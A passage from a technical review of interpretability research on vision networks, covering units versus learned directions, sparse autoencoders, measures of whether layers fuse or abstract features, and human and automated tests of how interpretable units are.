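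However, the advantage of K-means directions existed before training. An untrained network has learned no features, so part of the gain must come from the images or the search method. K-means groups images that produce similar activity, so the top images for each direction are likely to look alike. Training did change what the directions responded to. Before training, colour predicted their responses best, and afterwards class labels did.

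The same method found more predictable directions in recordings from monkeys' visual cortex and in human brain scans. Each measured point in a brain scan combines the activity of many cells, so there is little reason to expect it to match a feature. It is hard to tell how much these results reveal about brains and networks, and how much they reflect the general usefulness of grouping similar patterns.

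Better directions can also exist without superposition, in which a layer has more features than units. Klindt and colleagues found similar scores with 128, 256 and 512 directions, and 128 is only half the number of units. Their automatic score agreed moderately with people's choices in early layers of a 50-layer ResNet but not well enough in later ones, so they concentrated on an early layer.

People took part directly in the experiments of *Local vs distributed representations* (2024). The researchers chose 80 units from 43 layers of a 50-layer ResNet and collected the 300 images that activated each one most. They then looked for patterns in the activity of the whole layer, using non-negative matrix factorisation. This method approximates the activations for each image as a sum of a few shared patterns:

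activations ≈ amount₁ × pattern₁ + amount₂ × pattern₂ + …

Neither the amounts nor the patterns can be negative, so a pattern can only add activity. Each pattern is a direction across units. For each of the 80 units, the researchers kept the direction that was most often the strongest in that unit's 300 images.

Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or direction and nine that activated it least. They then decided which of two other images belonged with the strongly activating ones. In all three experiments, which together produced 15,720 usable responses, participants did significantly better with directions than with units, and the advantage was greater in later layers.

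People can sometimes pass this test without recognising the feature. If all the weakly activating images show monkeys and one of the two choices is a monkey, the other must be correct. The second experiment therefore used weakly activating images from the same classes as the strongly activating ones, or from related classes. People then did much worse on single units in the last part of the network. But across the whole network, the difference between the first two experiments was not statistically significant, and the researchers thought the control had only partly worked.

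The design also favours directions. If a unit responds to cats in 200 of its top 300 images and to cars in the other 100, its examples may show both, but the most common pattern probably corresponds to cats alone. The test shows that a narrower and more consistent feature can be extracted from a unit's top images, as the superposition view predicts. It doesn't test whether a full set of directions, including those for cars and everything else, would be clearer on average than the full set of units.

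The researchers also removed each unit or direction from the network's activity and measured how much the score for the correct class fell. Removing a direction generally lowered the score more, especially in later layers. The directions therefore contribute to the network's classifications, as well as being meaningful to people. But a direction can include activity from many units, so removing it may lower the score more simply because it changes more of the layer.

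The researchers doubt that choosing between two images measures understanding. They describe the choice as a test of whether a set of images is visually coherent. Someone might see that nine images belong together without being able to explain what they have in common.

### Sparse autoencoders on vision models

A sparse autoencoder tries to find all of a layer's directions at once. It is a small second network with many more units than the layer it studies, and researchers train it to reproduce that layer's activations. It works in two steps:

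feature strengths = max(0, encoder weights × activations + bias)

rebuilt activations = strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt activations. It also limits the number of active features, either by penalising activity or by keeping only the strongest few. Without this limit, the autoencoder could copy the original units and learn nothing new.

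In the example with cats, cars and boats, an autoencoder with three features could use the three directions at 120 degrees for both encoding and decoding. For a car, the feature strengths would be 0, 1 and 0, so the autoencoder would recover the car from two polysemantic units. For a cat and a car together, the strengths would be 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the autoencoder would rebuild the activity at only half its strength. An autoencoder can thus reduce confusion between features, but features that occur together still interfere with each other in its encoder.

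Most early work with sparse autoencoders was on language models. By 2025, researchers were also applying them to vision models, in projects such as PatchSAE and USAE. These projects illustrate each feature with the dataset images that activate it strongly. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that this selection of images is unstable, because a small change in the activation cut-off can bring in different images and make a feature seem to mean something else.

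They used generated images instead. They trained a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, on one layer of the image model DINOv3 until it explained 85% of the variation in the activations. The transcoder kept 64 features active at a time. To illustrate a feature or neuron, they ran an image generator that turns random noise into a realistic picture in many small steps, and adjusted each step to increase the activation of that feature or neuron.

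In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues generated four images for each of 100 random features and 100 random neurons from DINOv3. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model that can also process images, rated how clearly each set of four showed a shared concept, from 1 (no visible concept) to 4 (a very clear one).

| | Average rating | Share rated above 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2.24 | 28% |
| Autoencoder features | 2.90 | 74% |

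The gap is large, but it partly depends on how well the generator works for each kind of target. Zhou and colleagues designed it for autoencoder features, and its settings may suit neurons less well. For one neuron they examined closely, three methods of generating images produced very different ones, often little more than textures. They interpret this as a sign of superposition, though poor image generation could produce similar results.

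The raters are less of a concern. In another test, four people and GPT-5.4 rated images that the same generator had produced for 100 features. GPT-5.4's average rating was 2.90, within the range of the four people's averages (2.31 to 3.57). However, the people didn't rate any neurons, so only GPT-5.4 compared features with neurons.

Autoencoder features can also change meaning with the strength of their activation. Zhou and colleagues generated images for one feature at increasing activation levels. At low levels, the images showed green surfaces and white lines like those of a tennis court. At high levels, they consistently showed a tennis ball in varied surroundings. A label based on the strongest activations would miss the court. La Rosa and colleagues had found similar shifts in ordinary units.

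### Why the comparisons disagree

An earlier analysis found much less benefit. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), an automatic estimate of how well people could predict which images activate a unit. A score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect prediction. They trained standard and gated sparse autoencoders on a layer of InceptionV1. The gated version computes separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is. The original units averaged 0.912. Features from both kinds of autoencoder scored about the same as the original units, and neither kind was systematically better than the other.

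The result depends on the layer. InceptionV1 had the highest average score of the 835 models that Zimmermann and colleagues compared, so its units left little room for improvement. In a second experiment, they trained standard autoencoders on a less interpretable layer of a 50-layer ResNet, where the original units averaged 0.854. With ten times as many features as units, the score rose as high as 0.922, which closes almost half the gap to a perfect score. The worst setting they tried reached 0.892.

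These autoencoders also scored higher when fewer features were active. The score was 0.892 with an average of 233 active features and 0.922 with 41, but it fell slightly to 0.918 with 35. Two studies of the same layer could therefore reach different conclusions because one allowed more features to be active. Zimmermann and colleagues write in their main text that there is "no systematic difference", which fits the InceptionV1 experiment but not this one.

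The results also depend on the testing method. The MIS uses the natural images that activate a unit most and least. A polysemantic unit can get a high score if its strongest images all show the same thing, even if something unrelated activates it more weakly. An autoencoder that separated the two would then improve the score very little. Tests with generated images can instead underrate a unit. If the generator fails for a unit, a rater sees four unclear pictures and gives a low rating, although the unit might respond consistently to photographs.

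The published comparisons also differ in other ways, and the effects of these differences can't be separated. The MIS experiments covered one layer each of two networks trained on labelled images. Zhou and colleagues used one layer of DINOv3, which learned without labels, and a different kind of autoencoder. The tests with people found a larger advantage for directions in later layers, but they used matrix factorisation and selected one direction per unit. A better comparison would run both kinds of test on units and autoencoder features from the same layers, with human raters and with an untrained network as a control.

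Averages over features can be misleading as well. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that most evaluations count every feature equally, although a few features account for much of an autoencoder's activity. They measure a feature's dominance on an input as

dominance = the feature's activation ÷ the total activation of all features

Interpretability scores usually count every feature equally. If 90 of 100 features have a clear meaning but the 10 unclear ones supply half of the activity, the usual score is 90%, while a score weighted by activity is 50%. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of autoencoders trained on language models and found that the most dominant features were less interpretable than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another. In autoencoders with between 4,000 and 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features typically supplied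 7.8% of the activity, and sometimes more than 30%.

Dominance tended to be greater when fewer features were allowed to be active. The sparser ResNet autoencoders with the better MIS might therefore have concentrated more of their activity in a few unclear features. Nobody has shown that this happens in vision models, but neither the MIS averages nor the ratings of 100 random features would reveal it if it did.

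Research on language models has also revived the case for single units. Researchers turned to autoencoders largely because neurons in language models seemed hard to interpret. Yet Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as autoencoders do, and used them to trace how a model computes its output. This weakens the argument that researchers must replace units before they can trace a network's computations, although a computation that involves only a few units may still include units that are hard to describe.

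Units are more practical than directions for comparing layers because the network's design fixes their number. Researchers choose the number of features in an autoencoder, and a larger autoencoder may produce more interpretable features from the same layer. Counts of directions are therefore comparable only if the autoencoders have similar sizes and limits on activity. Counts of units avoid this problem but can miss much of what a layer has learned. The rotated AlexNet layer had only a fifth as many unique detectors as the original, yet it contained the same information.

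## Measuring whether a layer combines features or abstracts them

If layers assemble features, many units in an ordinary layer should need several inputs at once, or accept several versions of the same thing. If most layers only refine features, most units should depend mainly on one earlier feature that already represents what they do. InceptionV1's car and dog-head circuits are too few to show how common fusion and abstraction are in a given layer. No published study appears to label a network's layers as "feature fusion" or "feature abstraction". Researchers have instead traced links between layers, measured the geometry of activations and tested which concepts each layer represents, mostly to answer other questions.

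### What a measure would have to detect

Take the car unit max(0, wheel + window − 1) and the dog unit max(0, left + right), with each feature either absent (0) or present (1). Switching off one earlier unit at a time, which is an ablation, has these effects:

| Picture | Nothing switched off | One input off | The other input off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a wheel and a window | 1 | 0 (no wheel) | 0 (no window) |
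| Dog facing left | 1 | 0 (no left) | 1 (no right) |
| Dog facing right | 1 | 1 (no left) | 0 (no right) |

For the car, both inputs matter on the same picture, while for the dogs only one input matters on each picture, and which one varies. For a unit that only refines an earlier feature, the same single input would matter on almost every picture.

A measure can separate fusion from abstraction only if it gives results for individual pictures, or at least for groups of similar ones. Averaged over all the dog pictures, "left" and "right" are equally important, as "wheel" and "window" are over all the car pictures, so the averages don't show which unit fuses features and which abstracts them. Even picture-by-picture results don't distinguish abstraction from polysemanticity, so someone still has to judge whether the things a unit responds to are versions of one thing.

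The layer similarity scores that Nguyen and colleagues used can't provide this information because the scores compare whole layers, not the inputs that a unit needs.

### Links between concepts in different layers

*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) maps how the concepts in one layer contribute to those in later layers. It treats a concept as a pattern of activity across a whole layer, so a concept doesn't need its own unit. The method also needs no predefined list of concepts.

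The method works on one class at a time, such as tow trucks. It divides each picture into regions with similar activations, starting at the last layer and subdividing the regions at each earlier one. It then blanks out everything outside a region, runs the region through the network again, and groups regions that produce similar activations into concepts.

To link two concepts, the program trains a linear classifier to separate regions showing the earlier concept from random pictures. This gives a direction for the concept in the earlier layer. The program then calculates whether a small nudge in that direction would bring the later layer's activations closer to the later concept:

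link weight = (regions of the later concept for which the nudge helps) ÷ (all regions of the later concept)

If the nudge helps for 45 of 60 regions, the weight is 0.75.

In a 16-layer VGG network, the map for tow trucks links wheels and patches of asphalt in the eighth layer to "wheel on the road" in the ninth, which looks like fusion. The map for jays in GoogLeNet has separate concepts for blue jays and other jays in its last layer, which are more specific than a general concept of a bird. People arrived at both descriptions by looking at example regions.

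Kowal and colleagues also counted concepts and links in every layer of three networks, averaging over ten classes. The number of concepts per class peaked at around 20, about 30–40% of the way through the network, and fell to two at the end, usually the object and its background. The branching factor, or number of links per concept, ranged from 5 to 15 before also falling to about two. When they sampled only four layers from a wider range of networks, branching declined gradually in convolutional networks but stayed steady in transformers until the final layer.

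The branching measure doesn't distinguish fusion from abstraction, so it doesn't support reading high branching as fusion or the later decline as abstraction. A little more "wheel" raises the car unit whenever a window is present, and a little more "left" raises the dog unit whichever way the dog faces. Both links would get the maximum weight, and each unit has two such links. The decline also follows partly from the number of concepts in each layer, since a concept can't have more than two links to a layer that contains only two concepts. The method also subdivides regions as it works backwards, which tends to give early layers more material for separate concepts.

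The links seem to reflect something the network uses. Suppressing a discovered concept lowered accuracy faster than suppressing a random direction. Concepts with stronger paths to the class also tended to produce higher scores for that class when the network received only their regions as input. Neither check depends on whether a concept arose by fusion or by abstraction.

### Finding the earlier units that a unit needs

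Ablation, which means removing units and measuring the effect, comes closer to the table above. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit by the 50 image patches that activate it most. It defines the unit's core units as the small set in the previous layer whose removal most changes which patches are in that top 50. If only 12 of the original patches remain after a removal, the overlap is 12/50, or 0.24. A lower overlap means the unit depended more on the removed units.

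NeurFlow defines dependence by ablation, but a layer of 512 units contains about 10³⁰ sets of 16, too many to test. Cao and colleagues therefore approximate the search by scoring each earlier unit with integrated gradients and keeping the 16 with the largest scores. This method raises the earlier unit's activation from zero in small steps, averages how strongly the later unit reacts, and multiplies that average by the original activation.

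The approximation worked fairly well in a 50-layer ResNet and in GoogLeNet. In each layer tested, Cao and colleagues found that only a few random sets of units changed the top patches more than the chosen sets of the same size did. In every layer, the scores of single units had a correlation above 0.6 with the effect of removing them. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, masking the core units reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while masking the same number of random units hardly changed it.

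The correlation weakened for larger sets, perhaps partly because layers mix fusion and abstraction. Removing the wheel detector already silences the car unit, so also removing the window detector has no further effect. But removing both dog detectors affects twice as many pictures as removing one, so adding up the detectors' separate scores can't give the right combined effect in both cases.

One step in NeurFlow could still help distinguish combining from abstracting. It groups a unit's top patches by their activations in the previous layer and calculates separate weights for each group. Suppose the dog unit's 50 patches split into 25 left-facing and 25 right-facing heads. Over all 50 patches, each input has a weight of 0.5, the same as the wheel and window inputs to the car unit. Within the groups, the dog unit's weights become 1 and 0 for the left-facing heads and 0 and 1 for the right-facing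 ones. The car unit's patches form a single group, so its weights stay at 0.5 each.

Cao and colleagues use the groups to deal with polysemantic units, and don't count how many units in each layer show either pattern. Such a count would still need to be checked with single ablations. A unit with a low threshold might respond to a wheel or a window alone, but its strongest patches could all show both because the two together activate it more.

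### How many dimensions a layer uses

Another approach is to study the cloud of points that a set of pictures forms in a layer's activation space, rather than individual units. The cloud's intrinsic dimension is the number of values needed to locate a point within it. For example, photographs of an object on a turntable may have thousands of pixels each, but if only the angle changes, their intrinsic dimension is 1 because the angle is enough to identify each photograph.

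TWO-NN, a common way to estimate intrinsic dimension, compares the distances from each picture to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If points are spread evenly in d dimensions, the median ratio of the second distance to the first is 2^(1/d). This is 2 in one dimension, 1.07 in ten and 1.007 in a hundred, so the estimate is very sensitive to small errors when the dimension is high.

*Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) applied three estimators of intrinsic dimension to AlexNet, a 16-layer VGG network and ResNets with 18 and 34 layers, using 500 images at a time. In each network, the estimated dimension rose in the early layers and then fell towards the output. In AlexNet and the VGG network, it peaked at the second max-pooling layer, less than a quarter of the way through. *Prune and distill* (2022) reports the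 same pattern in the visual cortex of rats, where the dimension rose over three successive areas and fell in the fourth.

The early rise in this profile must be a rise in the estimated dimension, because the dimension itself, taken literally, cannot increase from one layer to the next. A layer's output depends only on its input, so if one number determines the picture, the same number determines every activation in every later layer, and combining features cannot add a second. The rise is therefore not evidence that early layers multiply features by combining them, though this argument does not rule out that later layers abstract them.

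*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) explains how this can happen. If 100 points are scattered over a strip 1,000 units long and 1 unit wide, neighbouring points are typically several units apart, so the strip looks like a line and the estimate is close to 1, although the true dimension is 2. If a layer shrinks the length and leaves the width alone, the estimate rises to 2. In photographs, brightness and contrast may correspond to the long side. This explanation fits an earlier conjecture, cited in *Prune and distill*, that the rise comes from pruning such low-level information. Discarding brightness would be a very basic kind of abstraction, so the rising part of the curve may reflect abstraction more than fusion.

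*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) offers some support. In a deep convolutional network, pictures that were neighbours as raw pixels were no longer neighbours by about the layer where the dimension peaks. But neighbours are a poor guide to similarity in that layer, because one picture was a near neighbour of 75,663 of the 90,000 pictures tested and is very unlikely to have resembled them all.

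The later fall in dimension is probably not just an estimation error, since networks trained on artificial data with a known hierarchy of parts showed a steady decline with no early rise. Those networks were losing distinctions that the task didn't need. But fusion also loses distinctions, since the car unit turns two numbers, for wheel and window, into one, and the dog unit does the same with left and right. We can therefore tell from a falling dimension that a layer discards information, but not which operation is responsible.

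### General categories and simple textures

Another option is to pick concepts whose level of generality is known and see where they appear. The method in *HINT* (2022) looks for the units responsible for concepts at several levels, such as "animal" and "canine" in pictures of huskies. In a 19-layer VGG network, a classifier for "mammal" reached an F1-score of only 0.04 from a shallow layer, but about 0.8 from a deep one. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.)

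"Mammal" covers animals that look very different, so the result is consistent with layers becoming more abstract with depth. But the classifier, rather than the layer, could be doing the abstracting. If a deep layer had separate units for dogs, cats and cows, each combining heads, legs and fur, a classifier could score well by answering "mammal" whenever any of those units responded, even if no single unit responded similarly to all mammals. The shallow layer's small receptive fields may also partly explain its low score.

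Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, started instead with simple properties. They studied four convolutional network designs trained on five sets of agricultural images, and used standard formulas to describe the edges, textures and similar properties of image patches. They then used concept induction to match these properties to units, and tested each match on held-out images.

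Of 48,013 unit-property pairs, 27.4% passed. The average was 40.2% in middle layers and 12.0% in deep ones, and edges and textures passed most often. Deep units therefore seem to respond to something other than these simple properties. Either fusion or abstraction could explain this, since a unit for a whole leaf doesn't fire at every edge, and a unit for leaves in general ignores their texture. The low rate in deep layers may also be partly due to the patches, many of which showed mostly background and so gave units that detect the crop itself little to respond to.

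### The same concept in different contexts

*How are linear representations learned?* gives abstraction an exact definition, which makes it possible to say what the measure would do with fusion. It uses two concepts, shape and colour, and four kinds of picture: red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. In each layer, take the average activations for red squares and subtract those for red circles. This gives the direction from circle to square among red things. Do the same for blue things. The abstraction score for shape is the cosine similarity of the two directions:

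score = cos(red square − red circle, blue square − blue circle)

The score is 1 if the directions are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. If the score is high, a classifier trained to tell red squares from red circles should also work on blue ones.

Three small layers show how the score behaves.

| Units in the layer | Direction among red things | Direction among blue things | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
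| Red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0 |
| Square, circle | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| Square, circle, red, blue | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 1 |

The layer of fused units scores 0 and the layer that ignores colour scores 1, so here the measure does separate the two operations. Under the paper's symmetry assumptions, there is even a formula for the effect of fusion:

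score = (1 − r) ÷ (1 + r)

where r is the strength of the activity specific to combinations of shape and colour, divided by the strength of the activity for shape alone. If the combinations are a third as strong, the score is 0.5.

The layer in the last row of the table keeps colour in full and still scores 1, because the score requires only that shape and colour don't interfere. Abstraction in the sense of dropping a detail is a stronger condition. The score also detects only fusion between the two chosen concepts, so a unit that correctly fuses four sides into a square, whatever their colour, raises the score even though it combines features.

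For deep networks without rectifiers, the theory predicts a steady climb. Let A stand for the inverse hyperbolic tangent of the score, a rescaling that stretches out values close to 1. Combining two of the paper's results gives, for the end of training,

A(layer) = A(input) + [position ÷ (number of hidden layers + 1)] × [A(targets) − A(input)]

so the layers take equal steps from the abstraction of the raw pictures to that of the answers they are trained to give. If the answers are more abstract than the pictures, every layer is more abstract than the one before. If they are less abstract, the climb turns into a descent. This would happen in a task that depends heavily on combinations, such as telling red squares and blue circles from the other two kinds. Whether a layer abstracts or fuses thus depends on the task as well as on the layer's position.

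Real networks have rectifiers or similar functions, which the formula leaves out. The researchers trained small ResNets on computer-drawn scenes in which floor colour, wall colour, size and orientation varied at random. In an eight-layer network, the score for shape rose from layer to layer. It also rose through DINOv3, a large pretrained vision transformer. In recordings from monkeys, two concepts ("natural" and "has limbs") scored higher in a late visual area than in an earlier one.

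The theory also covers very wide two-layer networks with either of two common non-linear functions, one of which is a leaky rectifier. Applying such a function never raises a positive score and generally lowers it. This fits the car unit, which needs its rectifier in order to respond only to a combination. In DINOv3, removing the non-linear step just before the point of measurement raised the shape score or left it unchanged at every layer.

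These experiments provide the best evidence so far that later layers are more abstract in a precisely defined sense. However, they cover only a few concepts, and the score depends on training as well as on the layer. Larger starting weights lowered the last layer's highest score. In a network trained on the same kind of scenes, the score went up and down during training before settling well below 1.

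### What a deeper network does to its first layer

The same formula predicts how total depth affects a layer at a fixed position. Suppose the raw pictures score 0.2 and the targets score 0.9.

| Hidden layers in the network | Score in the first layer | Score in the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 0.32 | 0.87 |

Adding layers makes the last layer more abstract and the first layer less so, because the network spreads the abstraction over more layers. The last layer's abstraction rises by 0.16 as depth increases from one layer to four, but by only 0.03 from four to nine. If ordinary networks behave the same way, comparing "layer 1" or "layer 5" across networks of different depths is misleading, and a layer's relative position is a better guide.

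In the small ResNets, the last layer's score rose with network depth, as predicted. The published tests don't compare first layers, so only the linear theory supports the prediction for them. The prediction also assumes that all layers contribute equally, which is doubtful for very deep ResNets because they contain long runs of nearly redundant layers.

### A module that runs from objects to settings

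A recent example of rising abstraction comes from layers added to a finished network. In *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a three-layer module on the output of CLIP, the image-text model. They used forward-forward training, in which each layer has its own goal and learns without the error signal that ordinary training sends back from the output through all the layers. Each layer had to be strongly active for a pair of pictures from the same broad category and weakly active for a pair from different categories. Each category had its own units, which shared no weights with those of other categories.

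Tang and colleagues describe first-layer units that respond to specific objects, such as eggnog. A second-layer unit responds to chains, knots, padlocks, necklaces and hooks. This is a good example of abstraction because these objects share a function, fastening or linking things, rather than a visible part. A third-layer unit responds to pictures with water in the background, whatever is in front. Nobody specified which layer of the module should be more general.

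However, the order from objects to functions to settings rests on such examples, and Tang and colleagues didn't measure it. To test whether single units were consistent, they had a language model write a one-sentence explanation for each of 430 units, and two models checked it against descriptions of the 20 pictures that activated the unit most. The explanation fitted about 83% of the pictures according to one model and 82% according to the other. But the researchers had picked these units because their top pictures were alike, and a unit can be consistent at any level of generality.

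The module was also given two things that an ordinary network's middle layers don't get. Broad category labels, around 300 of them for ImageNet, determined which pictures counted as alike. And the module's first layer received CLIP's finished description of the whole picture, in which eggnog, padlocks and water may all have been easy to find already. The experiment shows that stacked layers can sort such a description into increasingly general groups, but it doesn't show how CLIP's own layers produced the description, whether by fusion, abstraction or refinement.

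## Whether a label survives tests on people and on the network

A label can describe the images that activate a unit most but reveal little about the unit. People who have studied those images may be unable to predict how the unit will respond to a new picture, so researchers test whether they can. The network may also work just as well without the unit, so researchers switch units off to check.

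### Choosing between two images

The standard experiment on people is a two-choice task from Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, and *Local vs distributed representations* used it to compare units with directions. A participant sees nine reference images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then picks which of two new photographs, the query images, activates it strongly, and rates their confidence. One query image comes from the top of the unit's range and one from the bottom, and guessing gives a score of 50%. Participants don't have to put the feature into words, so the task also works for features that no list of concepts contains. The task uses the unit's average activation over its whole map, so it ignores where in the picture the unit responds,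 while that location is central to Network Dissection.

Borowski and colleagues tested whether people learn more from generated images than from photographs. In a first experiment on InceptionV1, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with generated references and 92% of the time with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. With photographs, participants were also more confident, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds sooner. Without references, they did little better than chance.

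A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of references. With one strongly activating reference, participants scored 73% when it was a photograph and 64% when it was a generated image. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating references, they scored 91% and 72%, so the extra examples helped much more when they were photographs. Expertise made no significant difference. In the first experiment, units that earlier work had identified as especially interpretable were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference was not significant.

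Photographs may have an advantage because the query images are also photographs, so people can match them by general appearance. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to show how a unit behaves on real pictures. This supports using the task to measure usefulness, but it doesn't establish whether participants recognised the feature or only a resemblance. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right image.

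In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues made the task harder by asking people how covering part of a picture would change a unit's activation. According to *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), generated images helped people in this task too, but no more than photographs did.

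### 767 units and harder choices

In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues extended the two-choice task from one network to nine, including InceptionV1, several ResNets and two vision transformers. They chose a layer at random and then a unit within it, so that late layers with many units did not dominate the sample. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk had to pass practice questions before answering 40 real questions, mixed with five obvious ones to check that they were paying attention. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, of which 76,000 responses passed every quality check. About 30 people judged each unit, and its interpretability score was the share of correct answers.

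People scored around 80% on every network when the references were photographs and the queries were the most extreme photographs. Generated images helped less than photographs wherever the researchers tested both. This may be partly because engineers had developed the image-generating method mainly on InceptionV1, so Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the most important settings separately for each network, but the gap remained. Generated images helped considerably more for a ResNet trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input than for an ordinary ResNet, but still less than photographs.

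The scores depended heavily on the queries being extreme. For two 50-layer ResNets, one trained on ImageNet and the other a CLIP model, the researchers kept the same references but chose queries that activated each unit less strongly. With queries at the 99th percentile, where ten thousand pictures in a million activate the unit more strongly, scores with photographs fell steeply and scores with generated images fell almost to chance. At the 95th percentile, scores with photographs fell further.

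Scores fell much more for some units than for others, and the size of the drop was hard to predict from a unit's score on the easy version. People could predict a unit almost perfectly at its most extreme activations but find it hard to predict at slightly less extreme ones.

The harder version of the test would be unfair if a unit detected one thing at its strongest activations and another at slightly weaker ones, because the reference images would illustrate the wrong feature. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found a single smooth peak, so they expect the easy and hard queries to involve similar behaviour. This is weak evidence, because two features can together produce one smooth distribution, and La Rosa and colleagues found that the best label for a unit often changes with the strength of its activation. Even if the harder version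 is unfair for some units, a label based on the images that activate them most would still miss much of what they do.

The researchers also looked for a way to identify interpretable units without asking people. They expected units to be easier to interpret if their activity was concentrated in one spot of the picture or if they were active for only a few pictures, but neither property was a useful predictor.

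### The limits of generated images

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) reports a further problem with generated images, found without human participants. If a generated image explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as a photograph of a cat does. The researchers generated an image for each unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for one class. They then compared the activations each image produced in every layer with those produced by photographs.

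On the similarity scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The generated images scored close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers, where a generated cat was about as similar to a photographed cat as a photographed aeroplane or pizza was. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Some difference in the early layers is harmless, because a generated cat can have strange colours and still show what matters about cats. Differences in the middle layers are more of a concern, because that is where InceptionV1 has units for parts of objects. The generated image seems to activate the cat unit largely through a different path in the network than photographs do. Olah and colleagues are still right that everything in such an image raised the activation, but this doesn't show that photographs activate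 the unit in the same way. The test covered only last-layer units in one network, so the problem may be smaller for earlier units, whose images pass through fewer layers.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the problem goes beyond any particular way of generating images. Take two units that respond to fur, where "fur" is the share of the picture that fur covers:

unit A = fur

unit B = max(0, 10 × fur − 9)

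Units A and B both output 0 for a picture without fur and 1 for a picture that is all fur, so a perfect method could generate the same two images for each unit. For a picture that is 60% fur, unit A outputs 0.6 and unit B outputs 0. Nobody could tell from the generated images whether a unit's response to this picture will be closer to its maximum or its minimum.

The theorems extend this to neural networks in general. If someone knows only a unit's highest and lowest activations and the images that produce them, no method of predicting its response to other images can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing halfway between the two activations. Assuming that the response always rises with its inputs doesn't change this. A better guarantee is possible if, for example, the unit is a straight-line function of a single input, but units in vision networks are far more complicated.

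These are worst-case results, so generated images may still help with many actual units, as the score of 82% suggests. The same reasoning applies to photographs taken from the extremes of a unit's range, which fits the steep fall in scores when the queries became less extreme. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using generated images to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always alongside other evidence. They also showed that someone who can modify a network can make its generated images misleading while barely changing its behaviour on photographs. The account of InceptionV1's curve detectors is less vulnerable to these problems than most, because it also relies on drawn curves and on a version of the units with hand-set weights.

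### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing every unit in InceptionV1 with people would cost around $25,000. Klindt and colleagues used a program instead. It compared each query with the nine images that activated the unit most and chose the query with the closest single match. The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) of Zimmermann and colleagues extends this method by also using the weakly activating references and measuring how clear the choice is.

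The calculation starts with the similarity of two images according to DreamSim. This tool converts each image into lists of numbers using several vision networks, and compares the lists by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. Its developers adjusted the networks to agree with people's judgements of which images look alike. For each query, the program averages its similarity to the nine strongly activating references and subtracts its average similarity to the nine weakly activating ones:

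Δ = average similarity to strong references − average similarity to weak references

Suppose the averages are as follows.

| | Similarity to strong references | Similarity to weak references | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query that activates the unit strongly | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Query that activates the unit weakly | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.10 |

The program is right if the first Δ is larger than the second. Here the difference is 0.30 − (−0.10) = 0.40. A sigmoid function turns this difference into a probability of choosing correctly:

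p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α × difference))

If the difference is 0, p is 0.5, the same as guessing. The constant α controls how quickly p approaches 1 as the difference grows.

The formula multiplies the difference by α, but the published value of α, 0.16, is too small to produce the reported scores. In the example, p would be only 0.52. Even the largest difference that cosine similarities allow, 4, would give only 0.65, yet the paper reports average scores of 0.99 for some groups of units. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, has the same formula and value. Dividing by 0.16 would fit the reported scores. The example would then give p = 0.92, and a difference of 0.74 would be enough for 0.99. Neither version describes such a division, so this is an inference from the published numbers.

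The MIS is the average of p over 20 pairs of queries for the same unit. If p were 0.92 for 15 pairs and 0.5 for the other five, the unit's MIS would be about 0.82.

Zimmermann and colleagues chose α using 5% of the units from the 2023 study, so that the MIS would cover about the same range as people's scores. Across all the units in that study, the MIS had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores. Each human score is based on about 30 answers, and in a simulation of the resulting uncertainty, the highest correlation to expect was 0.82, so there was little room for improvement. The result depends on a good measure of similarity, as two older measures gave correlations of 0.70 and about 0.5.

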